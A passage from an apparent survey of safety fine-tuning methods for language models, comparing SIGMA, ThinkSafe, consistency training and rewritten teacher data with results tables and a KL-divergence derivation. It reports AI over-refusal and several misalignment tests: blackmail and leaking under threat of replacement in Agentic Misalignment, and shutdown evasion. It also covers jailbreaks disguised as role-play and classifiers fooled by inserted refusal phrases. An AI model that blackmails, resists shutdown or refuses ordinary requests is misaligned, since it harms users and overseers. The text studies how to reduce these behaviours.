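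They compared SIGMA with three simpler methods on the same model. Two were self-generated versions of deliberative alignment and Constitutional AI, which used prompts the model had written without the specification or the checks. The third was STAR-1 with the extra harmless examples. The table shows results for the models after supervised fine-tuning. In AgentHarm, the model uses software tools to carry out harmful or harmless tasks. In Agentic Misalignment, it runs a company's email, learns that it faces replacement, and has a chance to blackmail someone, leak information or cause a death. InstrumentalEval tests for power-seeking, such as evading shutdown.

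| Training | AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | Agentic Misalignment, % (lower is better) | InstrumentalEval, % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| STAR-1 | 16.3 | 65.3 | 27.2 | 52.6 |
| Constitutional AI | 26.0 | 78.3 | 35.3 | 50.0 |
| Deliberative alignment | 15.5 | 71.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| SIGMA | 14.8 | 76.7 | 3.8 | 19.7 |

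Most of the improvement comes from giving the model the specification when it writes its responses, since the simple version of deliberative alignment gets close to SIGMA on three of the four measures. SIGMA's lead is clearly larger than the margin of error only on Agentic Misalignment. That result is impressive because the training used only single-message descriptions of dilemmas, while the test has the model act as an agent.

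STAR-1's weaker results are not strong evidence against teacher-written data. STAR-1 has about 1,900 examples, mostly about refusing harmful requests in chat. SIGMA's tasks also cover oversight and self-interest, which two of these tests measure directly.

SIGMA modestly reduced capability. Scores fell from 85.2% to 82.0% on GPQA and from 86.8% to 84.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over-refusal stayed at about 1%.

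Training on reasoning that cites the rules can also lead the model to recite them. In an example from Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, the trained model quotes clause numbers and passages from the specification, even in its answer to the user, who has never seen the document. Developers can remove such citations before training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes putting a policy in the system prompt, sampling several reasoning traces, and having a separate model rewrite them so that they don't recite the policy. The policy itself is left out of the training data. Because the rewriter wrote part of Beam's training text, that text may be less close to the student's own style.

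### Can a model apply a rule it doesn't follow?

SIGMA provides the most direct evidence, because Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues kept only task pairs on which the model had failed at least once without the specification. They then trained on responses that satisfied the specification. The weakness is that the same model judged both the failures and the successes. If it misunderstands a rule, it will probably make the same mistake when writing and when judging.

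In a pilot for the deliberative alignment comparison, the model answered a sample of the simpler prompts with the specification in view, then judged its own responses and passed all of them. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues therefore left out the filter. The perfect pass rate could mean that the model applied the rules perfectly, that the prompts were easy, or that the judge was lenient.

The final tests are more reassuring, since models from other companies graded most of the safety results. If the model had only been approving its own mistakes, its Agentic Misalignment score probably wouldn't have fallen from 79.1% to 3.8%. So Qwen 3.6-27B can apply many rules that it doesn't follow by default. But it was already capable and had some safety training, so the finding may not hold for weaker models.

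The text of the rules also matters, because a student that learns from its own reading of a document also learns the document's mistakes. When Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues cut the specification down to its headings, training reduced misalignment less, so the explanations seem to help the model apply the rules. A specification with only the safety chapters reduced misalignment most, but the model's score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8.

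Models can also misapply rules, as DeepSeek-R1 did when Zhang, Zeng and colleagues gave it a set of policies. More capable models probably make fewer such mistakes. Bai and colleagues had models of several sizes choose the better of two replies in 438 comparisons, many about subtle harms. Larger models chose better, and reasoning step by step improved their choices further.

A model can also follow a rule in its prompt but not retain it after training. One of the five worked examples for Dromedary asks who Zhiqing Sun is, and the assistant replies that it lacks information about that person and asks for more context. When Sun, the project's lead researcher, and colleagues asked the finished Dromedary the same question, it invented a birth year and a professorship. They list this kind of failure as a limitation. They don't report whether the original model would have made the same mistake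 with the principles in its prompt, so the fault could lie in either the self-generated responses or the fine-tuning.

The behavior SIGMA's students learn also seems to depend on reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the trained model's score on Agentic Misalignment rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. The untrained model scored 84.0%, also without reasoning, so some of the learned behavior persisted.

For small models, it may be safer not to rely on the assumption. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Each prompt comes with a safe or unsafe label and a reference answer. The model uses these to write a structured document covering the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A larger model,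 Qwen3-32B, checks the result for accuracy and for agreement with the label and reference answer.

The student writes all the text, but it never has to decide whether a request is harmful. The average attack success rate fell from 30.4% to 8.4% for the smallest model and from 25.4% to 4.9% for the largest. General ability also rose, partly because the training included ordinary reasoning problems. However, someone has to provide a label and a reference answer for every prompt, work that a list of rules is supposed to save.

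## Steering the model to refuse and filtering what it writes

If the model can already refuse, one sentence in the prompt, rather than a long specification, is often enough to make it do so. It is harder to decide which requests should get that sentence and which responses to keep.

### Safety instructions in Llama 2

Meta used this approach in 2023 for Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of its Llama 2 models. After training the models on human-written safe responses and human preferences, Meta applied context distillation to requests that annotators had written to provoke harmful answers. The instructions it used for distillation included "You are a safe and responsible assistant".

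Annotators had also sorted the requests by type of risk, so the developers could specify what a good answer to each type should contain. For misinformation, they instructed the model to refute the false claim, supply evidence and suggest further reading. These tailored instructions raised the answers' safety scores more than the general ones did. The scores came from a reward model that Meta had trained on human judgments of which response to a request was safest.

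On ordinary requests, the instructions also made the answers worse and caused more false refusals, so the developers used them only on the provocative requests. Even on those, the instructions sometimes turned a good answer into a vague one. One user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. Without the instruction, the model explained that the symbol comes from a 19th-century cartoon by Thomas Nast. With the instruction, it lectured the user about stereotypes and didn't mention the cartoon.

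The developers therefore had the reward model score both answers and used the one written under the instruction only if it scored higher. This helped most on requests that the model had been handling very badly, and it left many good answers unchanged.

The screen's weakness is that a useless answer can get a high safety score. In another of Meta's experiments, a heavily safety-trained version of the model was asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. It warned the user against sexual activity with a pan. The safety reward model gave this answer 0.92 out of 1, and a separate helpfulness model gave it 0.07. Meta also used the safety reward model's scores to measure the benefit of the instructions, so its results don't show how many harmful answers the step prevented.

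### ThinkSafe

In ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues do the same for reasoning models. They use the prompts from SafeChain, which are labeled harmful or harmless. They put two sentences before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The frozen copy of the student answers the harmless prompts with no added instruction.

The copy writes one response per prompt, and the student trains for three passes on the responses that Llama Guard 3 accepts. Lee and colleagues use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

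Restricting the instruction to harmful prompts probably matters a lot. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a reminder to every prompt not to answer questions that violate regulations. The average safety rate of Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, rose from 68.9% to 84.2%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests chosen to look dangerous rose from 15.1% to 40.9%. This result comes from prompting the model, not training it, but a student trained on answers written under such a reminder would probably learn the same caution.

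The table shows the results for seven students. The first number in each cell is the safety average, which counts both harmful responses and over-refusal, so lower is better. The second is average accuracy on three mathematics tests and GPQA. Both are percentages.

| Student | Before safety training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
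| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 35.3 / 64.9 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 | 17.4 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 50.2 / 53.8 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 43.7 / 69.2 | 38.0 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 68.2 | 29.5 / 69.6 |
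| R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe had the best safety average for every student but the last, and it never lowered the reasoning score by more than about one point. The smallest Qwen3 model's reasoning score fell from 44.95% to 43.97% with ThinkSafe and to 39.86% with SafeChain. Teacher-written data didn't always hurt reasoning, though. SafeChain and STAR-1 both raised Qwen3-8B's score by more than two points, slightly more than ThinkSafe did.

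SafeChain made three of the four Qwen3 students less safe. On StrongReject, the 8-billion-parameter model's harmful responses rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. This is probably because SafeChain's teacher, which responded safely to only about half of StrongReject, was less safe than these students. Lee and colleagues found the same in larger students. Qwen3-14B's safety average, where lower is safer, rose from 17.4% to 33.1% with SafeChain and fell to 3.0% with ThinkSafe.

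The SafeChain comparison is the fairest in the table because the two methods use the same prompts and number of training passes. But SafeChain's responses came from a teacher that wasn't instructed to refuse, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the responses from the effect of the instruction.

Lee and colleagues partly address this by giving the same instruction to larger models from the student's own family. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled student, self-generated data gave a better ratio of reasoning gain to safety gain than data from the larger teachers. For Qwen3-0.6B, data from every source reduced reasoning performance somewhat. Data from a similar-sized model of a different family did more damage.

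Small students also remained quite unsafe. After ThinkSafe, Qwen3-0.6B still gave harmful responses to 40.4% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the smallest R1-distilled student did so for 74.1% of those in StrongReject. Yet when the prompt included the refusal instruction, Llama Guard had accepted about 95% of the first model's responses to harmful prompts and 87% of the second's. Both models could refuse when instructed to, but training carried only part of that over to requests without the instruction. Training worked much better for Qwen3-4B, whose HarmBench rate fell from 38.2% to 9.6%.

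### Why plain sampling fails

Lee and colleagues prove that the student's own safe responses, sampled without any instruction, are the closest safe target to its original behavior. The instruction therefore moves the data a little further from the student. Sampling without it nevertheless failed in their experiment.

They followed SafeChain's rule of keeping a prompt only if all five sampled answers are safe. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the rule keeps the prompt with probability p⁵. For example, if the model answers 1,000 harmful prompts safely 30% of the time and another 1,000 safely 90% of the time, the rule keeps 0.24% of the first group, or about two prompts, and 59% of the second, or about 590. Nearly all of the training data then comes from prompts the model already answers safely most of the time, so training on it changes little. Qwen3-8B's safety average,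 where lower is better, rose slightly from 19.6% to 21.3%.

The strict rule causes much of this. Keeping a prompt if at least one of the five answers was safe would retain 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the first group. Lee and colleagues do not report testing that version. It would still discard most of the worst prompts, because a model that answers safely 2% of the time would produce a safe answer in five tries for only about 10% of them. With the instruction, the model gives a usable refusal to most prompts on the first try.

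Instructing the model to refuse doesn't always work on the first try. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) applied the ThinkSafe recipe to political persuasion so that Qwen3-8B would refuse requests for propaganda and targeted manipulation but keep answering factual questions about politics. After one instructed attempt per prompt, the filter found no refusal for 8,009 prompts, 19.9% of the total. In ThinkSafe, the filter removed just 0.16% of the same model's responses to harmful prompts.

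Two differences probably explain the gap. López-Ávila and colleagues required an actual refusal, while Lee and colleagues required only a safe response. Qwen3's earlier safety training also seems to have covered political persuasion poorly, since the model refused only 9.5% of these prompts before further training.

Dropping the failed prompts would create a milder form of the five-of-five problem, so López-Ávila and colleagues retried them up to four times with progressively stronger instructions, which left only 79 prompts without a refusal. They also tried pairing each failed prompt with a general-purpose refusal. They don't claim that either method produced a better final model.

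Their results also show how much the harmless half of the data matters. Training on the completed set of refusals alone raised political refusals to 84.8% and cut harmful responses on three general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but it also raised refusals of XSTest's harmless requests from 2% to 74%.

Adding about 5,000 harmless SafeChain prompts to the single-attempt refusals reduced over-refusal to 15.2% with SafeChain's own answers and to 5.2% with the student's answers. Training on the student's answers gave slightly worse results on harmful requests. Those answers had also passed a check for refusals that SafeChain's answers had not, so the lower over-refusal may not be entirely due to the student having written them.

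López-Ávila and colleagues used a generator to turn harmful prompts into harmless requests on the same subject, and added about 5,000 of these to the training data. On new matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, refusals of the harmless request fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful one fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

### What the filter can miss

A filter can also accept responses that it should reject. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that inserting a refusal phrase into a harmful response can lead safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, to label it harmless. This is a problem for ThinkSafe because an instruction to refuse will fill the responses with such phrases, even when the student goes on to help. Meta's testers saw early versions of Llama 2-Chat call a topic inappropriate, then continue with "With that said, here's how".

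Lee and colleagues repeated their experiments with WildGuard as the filter and got nearly the same results. For Qwen3-4B, the safety average was 4.9% instead of 5.1%. This is only partly reassuring, because the two classifiers may share the weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that, in WildGuard's training data, responses to harmful prompts that contained refusal phrases were almost always labeled harmless.

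The filter removed less than 0.4% of the responses to harmful prompts from the larger Qwen3 students, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. The instruction was therefore responsible for nearly all of the refusals in their training data.

### Reasoning traces and wording

To test whether ThinkSafe's refusals need to include the student's reasoning, Lee and colleagues removed it from the refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts. The safety average (lower is safer) of the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled student rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, about where it had been before any safety training. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the average rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1%.

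The Qwen3 results are more mixed. Without the reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics and science tests fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, a far larger loss than any in the main results. The 0.6-billion-parameter model lost two points of accuracy, but its safety average improved slightly, falling from 29.6% to 27.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student becomes unstable when it has to think before some answers but not others, though they didn't test this directly.

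It also fits the earlier experiment with STAR-1, where deleting the reasoning made reasoning students less safe but worked well for ordinary chat models. The format of a refusal seems to matter even when the student wrote all of it.

Lee and colleagues also varied the wording of the instruction, but only on Qwen3-0.6B. Putting the same two sentences after the prompt instead of before it made little difference. Asking the model to evaluate the prompt's risks or examine its harmful intent made the trained student less safe. Reasoning accuracy stayed about the same with every wording. A very small model may do better with a direct order, so a larger one might still benefit from the longer instructions.

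### Time compared with online training

Generating all the responses in advance saves a lot of time. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two on-policy methods, which generate responses during training. The first was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score combined Llama Guard's confidence that the response was safe with a check of the response's format. The second was on-policy self-distillation, with the refusal instruction as the hidden text.

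They also tried a variant of ThinkSafe that, on harmless prompts, minimizes the KL divergence between the frozen copy's next-token probabilities and the student's, instead of training the student on the copy's text alone. They used all four methods to train Qwen3-0.6B.

| Method | Hours, including data generation | Safety average, % (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 29.7 | 44.0 |
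| ThinkSafe with KL divergence | 3.45 | 26.4 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0 | 45.7 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 28.9 | 45.7 |

Both online methods preserved reasoning slightly better than basic ThinkSafe, but the KL variant nearly matched them and was the safest of the four. Generating ThinkSafe's data took only 27 minutes. The exact time ratios depend on the software, and Lee and colleagues wrote their own trainer for on-policy self-distillation. The comparison covers only their smallest student, so it doesn't show whether online training would be worth the extra time for a larger one.

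### Consistency training

A model can sometimes supply its own safe response without any instruction. Many models refuse a harmful request when a user asks plainly but answer it when the user disguises it, for example as part of a role-play. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use the model's refusal of the plain request as the training target for the disguised one. They tested the method on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

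Irpan and colleagues disguised harmful requests from HarmBench in several ways, such as adding a role-play, attaching misleading text, or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only each model's failures, the cases in which it refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The five-of-five rule, by contrast, mostly selects prompts that a model already handles. Irpan and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for one pass over its failures to reply to the disguised request with its original refusal.

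For comparison, Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 on refusals written by its predecessor, Gemma 2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the table, ClearHarm is a set of plainly harmful requests, which they disguised with a mixture of familiar and new jailbreaks. The last two columns show how many harmless but suspicious-looking requests the model answered.

| Model | Source of the refusals | Attack success on ClearHarm, % | XSTest answered, % | WildJailbreak harmless requests answered, % |
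|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | No training | 88.8 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| | The model itself | 33.7 | 86.0 | 92.4 |
| | Older model | 3.9 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | No training | 76.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| | The model itself | 11.0 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| | Older model | 6.1 | 83.3 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No training | 67.8 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| | The model itself | 2.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
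| | Older model | 11.2 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

Consistency training blocked most of the jailbreaks, but it also led Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Irpan and colleagues included no harmless examples in the training data, and they expect that adding some would fix this. The over-refusal figures are rough because they come from only 86 XSTest requests and 105 WildJailbreak requests.

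The two Gemma models became safer with an older model's refusals than with their own, but they also refused more harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the reverse pattern, so neither source was better overall.

Irpan and colleagues also tried making the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a prompt, consistent between plain and disguised prompts. This version needs no response text. It minimizes the average of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖² over the tokens that both prompts end with, where h is the current model's activations and h₀ is the original model's. It caused fewer refusals of harmless requests on WildJailbreak but stopped far fewer jailbreaks, and attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only to 52.2%.

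Their main argument for self-generated responses is that fixed datasets become outdated. A dataset can reflect an old refusal policy, or its responses can come from a weaker model and lower the student to that model's level. A model that writes its own training data avoids the second problem, and the data matches the model's current policy.

The evidence for lost capability is mixed. Irpan and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, in which the old responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on them cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on Gemini's own responses left it at 89.1%. In the jailbreak experiment, where the older model was only one generation behind, training on fresh responses gave MMLU scores 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than training on old ones.

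Jailbreak training itself may have lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score by more than that. The model scored 85.4% after training on its own refusals, about five points below the untrained model's score in the sycophancy experiment. The comparison isn't exact because Irpan and colleagues don't report an untrained score alongside the jailbreak results.

Consistency training also can't teach a model to refuse a disguised request if the model doesn't already refuse the plain version. If a developer changes the policy, the model has to learn the new response to plain requests in some other way before consistency training can extend it to disguised ones.

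## Measuring the gap between training data and model, and its cost in capability

Self-generated responses are meant to protect a model's other abilities because they are close to what the model would write anyway. Testing this requires a measure of closeness. In arguing for ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues use KL divergence to separate the change that any safety training has to make from the extra change that comes from unfamiliar refusals.

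### Unavoidable and avoidable cost

Take one harmful request. Let p be the student's probability distribution over whole responses before safety training, and let α be the total probability of the safe ones. Removing the unsafe responses and scaling up the rest gives p⁺, the distribution of the student's own safe responses, so p⁺(y) = p(y)/α for each safe response y. Training aims at a target distribution r that contains only safe responses. Whatever that target is,

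D(r ‖ p) = −log α + D(r ‖ p⁺).

The proof takes three steps:

1. By definition, D(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) log( r(y) / p(y) ). The sum covers only safe responses, because r gives the others no probability.
2. For each safe response, p(y) = α p⁺(y), so log( r(y) / p(y) ) = log( r(y) / p⁺(y) ) − log α.
3. Multiplying by r(y) and adding up gives D(r ‖ p⁺) from the first part. The second part gives −log α, because the probabilities r(y) add up to 1.

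The −log α term is the part of the gap that comes from no longer complying, and it is the same for every safe target. The D(r ‖ p⁺) term is the avoidable part. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the target exactly matches the distribution of the student's own safe responses.

Suppose the small model in the PIN example complies with probability 0.80. Otherwise it gives one of three refusals: a short apology (0.15), an apology that suggests going to the bank (0.04), or a formal explanation like the large model's (0.01). The table compares three safe targets, using natural logarithms.

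| Distribution | Complies | Short apology | Apology with suggestion | Formal explanation | KL divergence from the student | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | – |
| Student's own refusals | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Student instructed to refuse | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.06 |
| Teacher | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 4.01 | 2.40 |

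The unavoidable part of the gap is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. The teacher's avoidable part is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.75) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.40. The formal explanation contributes the only positive term, because the teacher usually gives it and the student almost never does.

The unavoidable gap depends only on the student. It would be 0.11 for a model that already refuses this request 90% of the time and 3.91 for one that refuses it 2% of the time. Very unsafe models therefore have to change a lot even if they write all their own training data.

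ThinkSafe's instruction changes the proportions of the student's own refusals, so its training target doesn't match them exactly. Suppose the instruction raises the probabilities of the three refusals to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, which are 3.6, 6.75 and 9 times their original values. If all three had risen by the same factor, the avoidable cost would be zero. Lee and colleagues prove that this cost is at most log(1 + V), where V is the variance of the factors divided by the square of their mean, both weighted by p⁺. Here V is 0.13, so the cost is at most 0.12, and its actual value is 0.06.

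ThinkSafe gives no instruction on harmless requests, so its targets there have no avoidable gap from the student. Its targets are therefore closer to the student than a teacher's if the teacher's avoidable gap, averaged over all the training requests, is larger than the gap the instruction adds on the harmful ones. That will often be true, but a teacher that favored the same short apology as the student could produce closer targets than a badly worded instruction would.

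### What the identity does not show

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the student keeps its abilities, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge this.

One reason is that the calculation treats every response as unrelated to the others. The teacher's avoidable cost would still be 2.40 if the formal explanation differed from the short apology by only a comma. The calculation also doesn't account for variety. A target that always gave the short apology would have an avoidable cost of only 0.29, but the student would then see the same sentence in every refusal. In the experiments by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, training on one fixed refusal badly hurt a student's performance in mathematics. The student hadn't written that refusal, but repetition might do damage regardless of who wrote the response.

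The identity also describes the target, while capability depends on the trained model. For harmless requests, Lee and colleagues show that training can change the average response quality, scored from 0 to 1, by at most (1 − α) + √(δ/2). Here α is the share of the student's original responses to these requests that pass the safety filter, and δ is the KL divergence between the target and the trained student.

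The first part is tiny for larger students, since the filter rejected only 0.74% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmless requests. The second part can be large. If the trained student differs from the target by 0.002 per token over a 1,000-token response, δ is 2 and the limit is above 1, which allows any change. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the training data, not to a mathematics test.

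### Perplexity and swapped data

Lee and colleagues measured each dataset's perplexity under the student model before training, because nobody can list the probability of every response a real model might give. Lower perplexity means more predictable data. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35.

The logarithm of perplexity combines the KL divergence, which a better-matched model could reduce, with the variety of the text. A teacher with many ways of refusing would therefore get a higher perplexity than a repetitive one, even at the same KL divergence. Still, a gap this large probably reflects unfamiliar text.

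However, the same student shows no sign of the damage expected from the gap. Its reasoning score stayed within half a point of where it started after training on either dataset. This may be because it trained on relatively little unfamiliar text. It made five passes over STAR-1's 1,000 examples, compared with three passes over nearly 40,000 for ThinkSafe.

SafeChain, which matches ThinkSafe in requests and passes, lowered the same student's score by about four points. It also lowered the scores of the larger Qwen3 models, from 82.6% to 79.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 82.7% to 79.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. ThinkSafe left both within half a point of their original scores.

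Lee and colleagues also swapped data between models of similar size. They had Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model each write responses under the usual refusal instruction, then trained each model on the other's responses. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy, far more than it lost with any dataset from a larger teacher. The R1-distilled model improved its safety average by 14.3 points but also lost reasoning ability. A second swap, between Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, had the same pattern. The R1-distilled model's safety average improved by 25.3 points, and both models reasoned worse.

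These swaps show that matching the teacher's size to the student's isn't enough. They are weaker evidence about style, because the models also differ in ability. The small R1-distilled model reasons less well than Qwen3-1.7B, so Qwen3 may have picked up worse reasoning along with a different style. But worse reasoning in the training data can't explain why the R1-distilled student also got worse when it trained on Qwen3's data.

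### Rewriting the teacher's text

A more direct way to study the gap is to keep the teacher's decisions and change only the wording. Yang and colleagues did this for ordinary fine-tuning, mostly with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. They fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using either the original solutions or the model's own rewrites of them. The share of harmful requests the model handled safely fell from 99.8% to 82.1% with the original solutions and to 87.1% with the rewrites.

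The effect on general helpfulness was much larger. GPT-4 compared Llama's replies to everyday instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, and rated Llama's better 66.0% of the time before fine-tuning. This fell to 23.4% after training on the original solutions but was 66.7% after training on the rewrites. Scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed with either version, so training on the original solutions seems to have damaged the model's way of responding more than its knowledge.

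*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to safety data. The student was s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the main model in the safety tax experiments, which Tiansheng Huang, the paper's second author, led.

The student rewrites the teacher's reasoning and answer separately, following prompts such as "Express this reasoning in your own words". These prompts contain the teacher's text but not the user's request, so the student cannot comply with that request. Xie and colleagues then check whether the student reasons for more than 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, and they detect such comments by searching for words such as "rephrase". If the reasoning or the answer fails a check, they use the teacher's original for that part, so the final dataset can still contain some of the teacher's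 text.

The student trained for five passes on the original and rewritten versions of three datasets: DirectRefusal and STAR-1, which earlier experiments also used, and R1-ACT. R1-ACT has 959 examples whose reasoning works out what the request means, judges whether it is harmful, and then either stops or helps. In the table, reasoning is the average accuracy on four tests, in percent, and safety is the average percentage of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests.

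| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered 30.2 points of reasoning accuracy with DirectRefusal and 21.2 with R1-ACT, and safety fell little. With STAR-1 it recovered only 3.4 points, but it cut harmful responses on a fourth safety test from 17.1% to 4.8%. After training on any of the three rewritten datasets, the student's accuracy was still at least nine points below where it started.

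The difference between datasets suggests that rewriting may help partly by making the data more varied, as well as by making it more like the student's own text. DirectRefusal puts the same short thought before every refusal, and R1-ACT ends its harmful examples with a fixed sentence. Rewriting breaks up this repetition. STAR-1's reasoning is already long and varied, so it has less repetition to remove.

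The rewritten text may not have been very close to what the student would write on its own. In one STAR-1 example, the teacher's reasoning about breaking into a gun safe is conversational, with an "Okay" and a "Hmm". The student's version has the labels "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan", apparently because the rewriting prompt included an instruction to keep the same "safety decision and response plan". A student answering the user directly would probably not write these labels.

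Xie and colleagues also tried three variations with DirectRefusal. In one, they changed a few words of the rewriting prompt, which made little difference: average reasoning accuracy was 46.5% instead of 48.7%. In another, they used the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, whose average reasoning accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewrites. Safety was slightly lower with the rewrites, at 93.9% compared with 97.0% for the original data.

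The third variation used QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model, and a learning rate a fifth as large. With rewritten data, the student reached 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its reasoning score before training. The student trained on the original data scored the same as the untrained model on all three sets of harmful requests, so its training seems not to have worked and the comparison isn't informative. But the run with rewritten data shows that s1.1-7B can become much safer without losing reasoning ability, and gentler training may be much of the reason.

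### Varying the dose

Xie and colleagues next varied the amount of unfamiliar text, using a design that Yang and colleagues had applied to ordinary tasks. They trained the student on different numbers of original DirectRefusal examples, including 100, 300 and 600, and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number grew. When they instead kept the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from zero to 100%, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

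The second experiment is the better evidence because the amount of training stays the same. The exact figures look noisy, though, since training on 600 original examples seems to have produced 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other.

Both groups also measured how far the trained model had drifted from the original by comparing the two models' outputs. Xie and colleagues compared answers to mathematics problems for word overlap and similarity in meaning, and found that lower similarity went with lower accuracy. This correlation is weak evidence about the training data, because a student that has become bad at mathematics will write different solutions. Comparing the data itself with the untrained student, for example by measuring perplexity, would test the hypothesis better.

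At the other extreme, Xie and colleagues trained the student on only ten examples from each dataset. Average safety rose from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. They conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has, which ThinkSafe also assumes.

The conclusion is plausible because ten examples could hardly have taught the model what is dangerous. But the students had mostly learned to refuse. The untrained model answered every harmless request in XSTest, while the students trained on ten examples answered 51.8%, 30.2% and 43.8% respectively. A student trained on all 959 R1-ACT examples answered 81.2%. That set includes 100 harmless requests, whereas the ten sampled examples were all harmful. Xie and colleagues tested these students only on safety and over-refusal, so the result doesn't show that training on ten examples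 would preserve a model's reasoning ability.

### Does the gap cause the loss?

The rewriting experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, since the researchers changed the data and the student's ability changed with it. However, rewriting changes several things about the text, including its length, its variety, and its distance from the student.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the gap, although it used programming and mathematics data, not safety data. The researchers kept the human-written solutions but left the most surprising tokens, those with a perplexity above 2.5, out of the training loss. The model still read these tokens, which made up 20% to 24% of the total, as context but wasn't trained to produce them.

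Fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on full solutions to Python problems lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.2% in relative terms. Training on the model's own correct solutions lowered them by 8.1%, and training on the full solutions without the tokens the model considered improbable raised them by 0.4%. So a model can keep its other skills without writing any of its training data, as long as the training doesn't push it toward text to which it assigns low probability.

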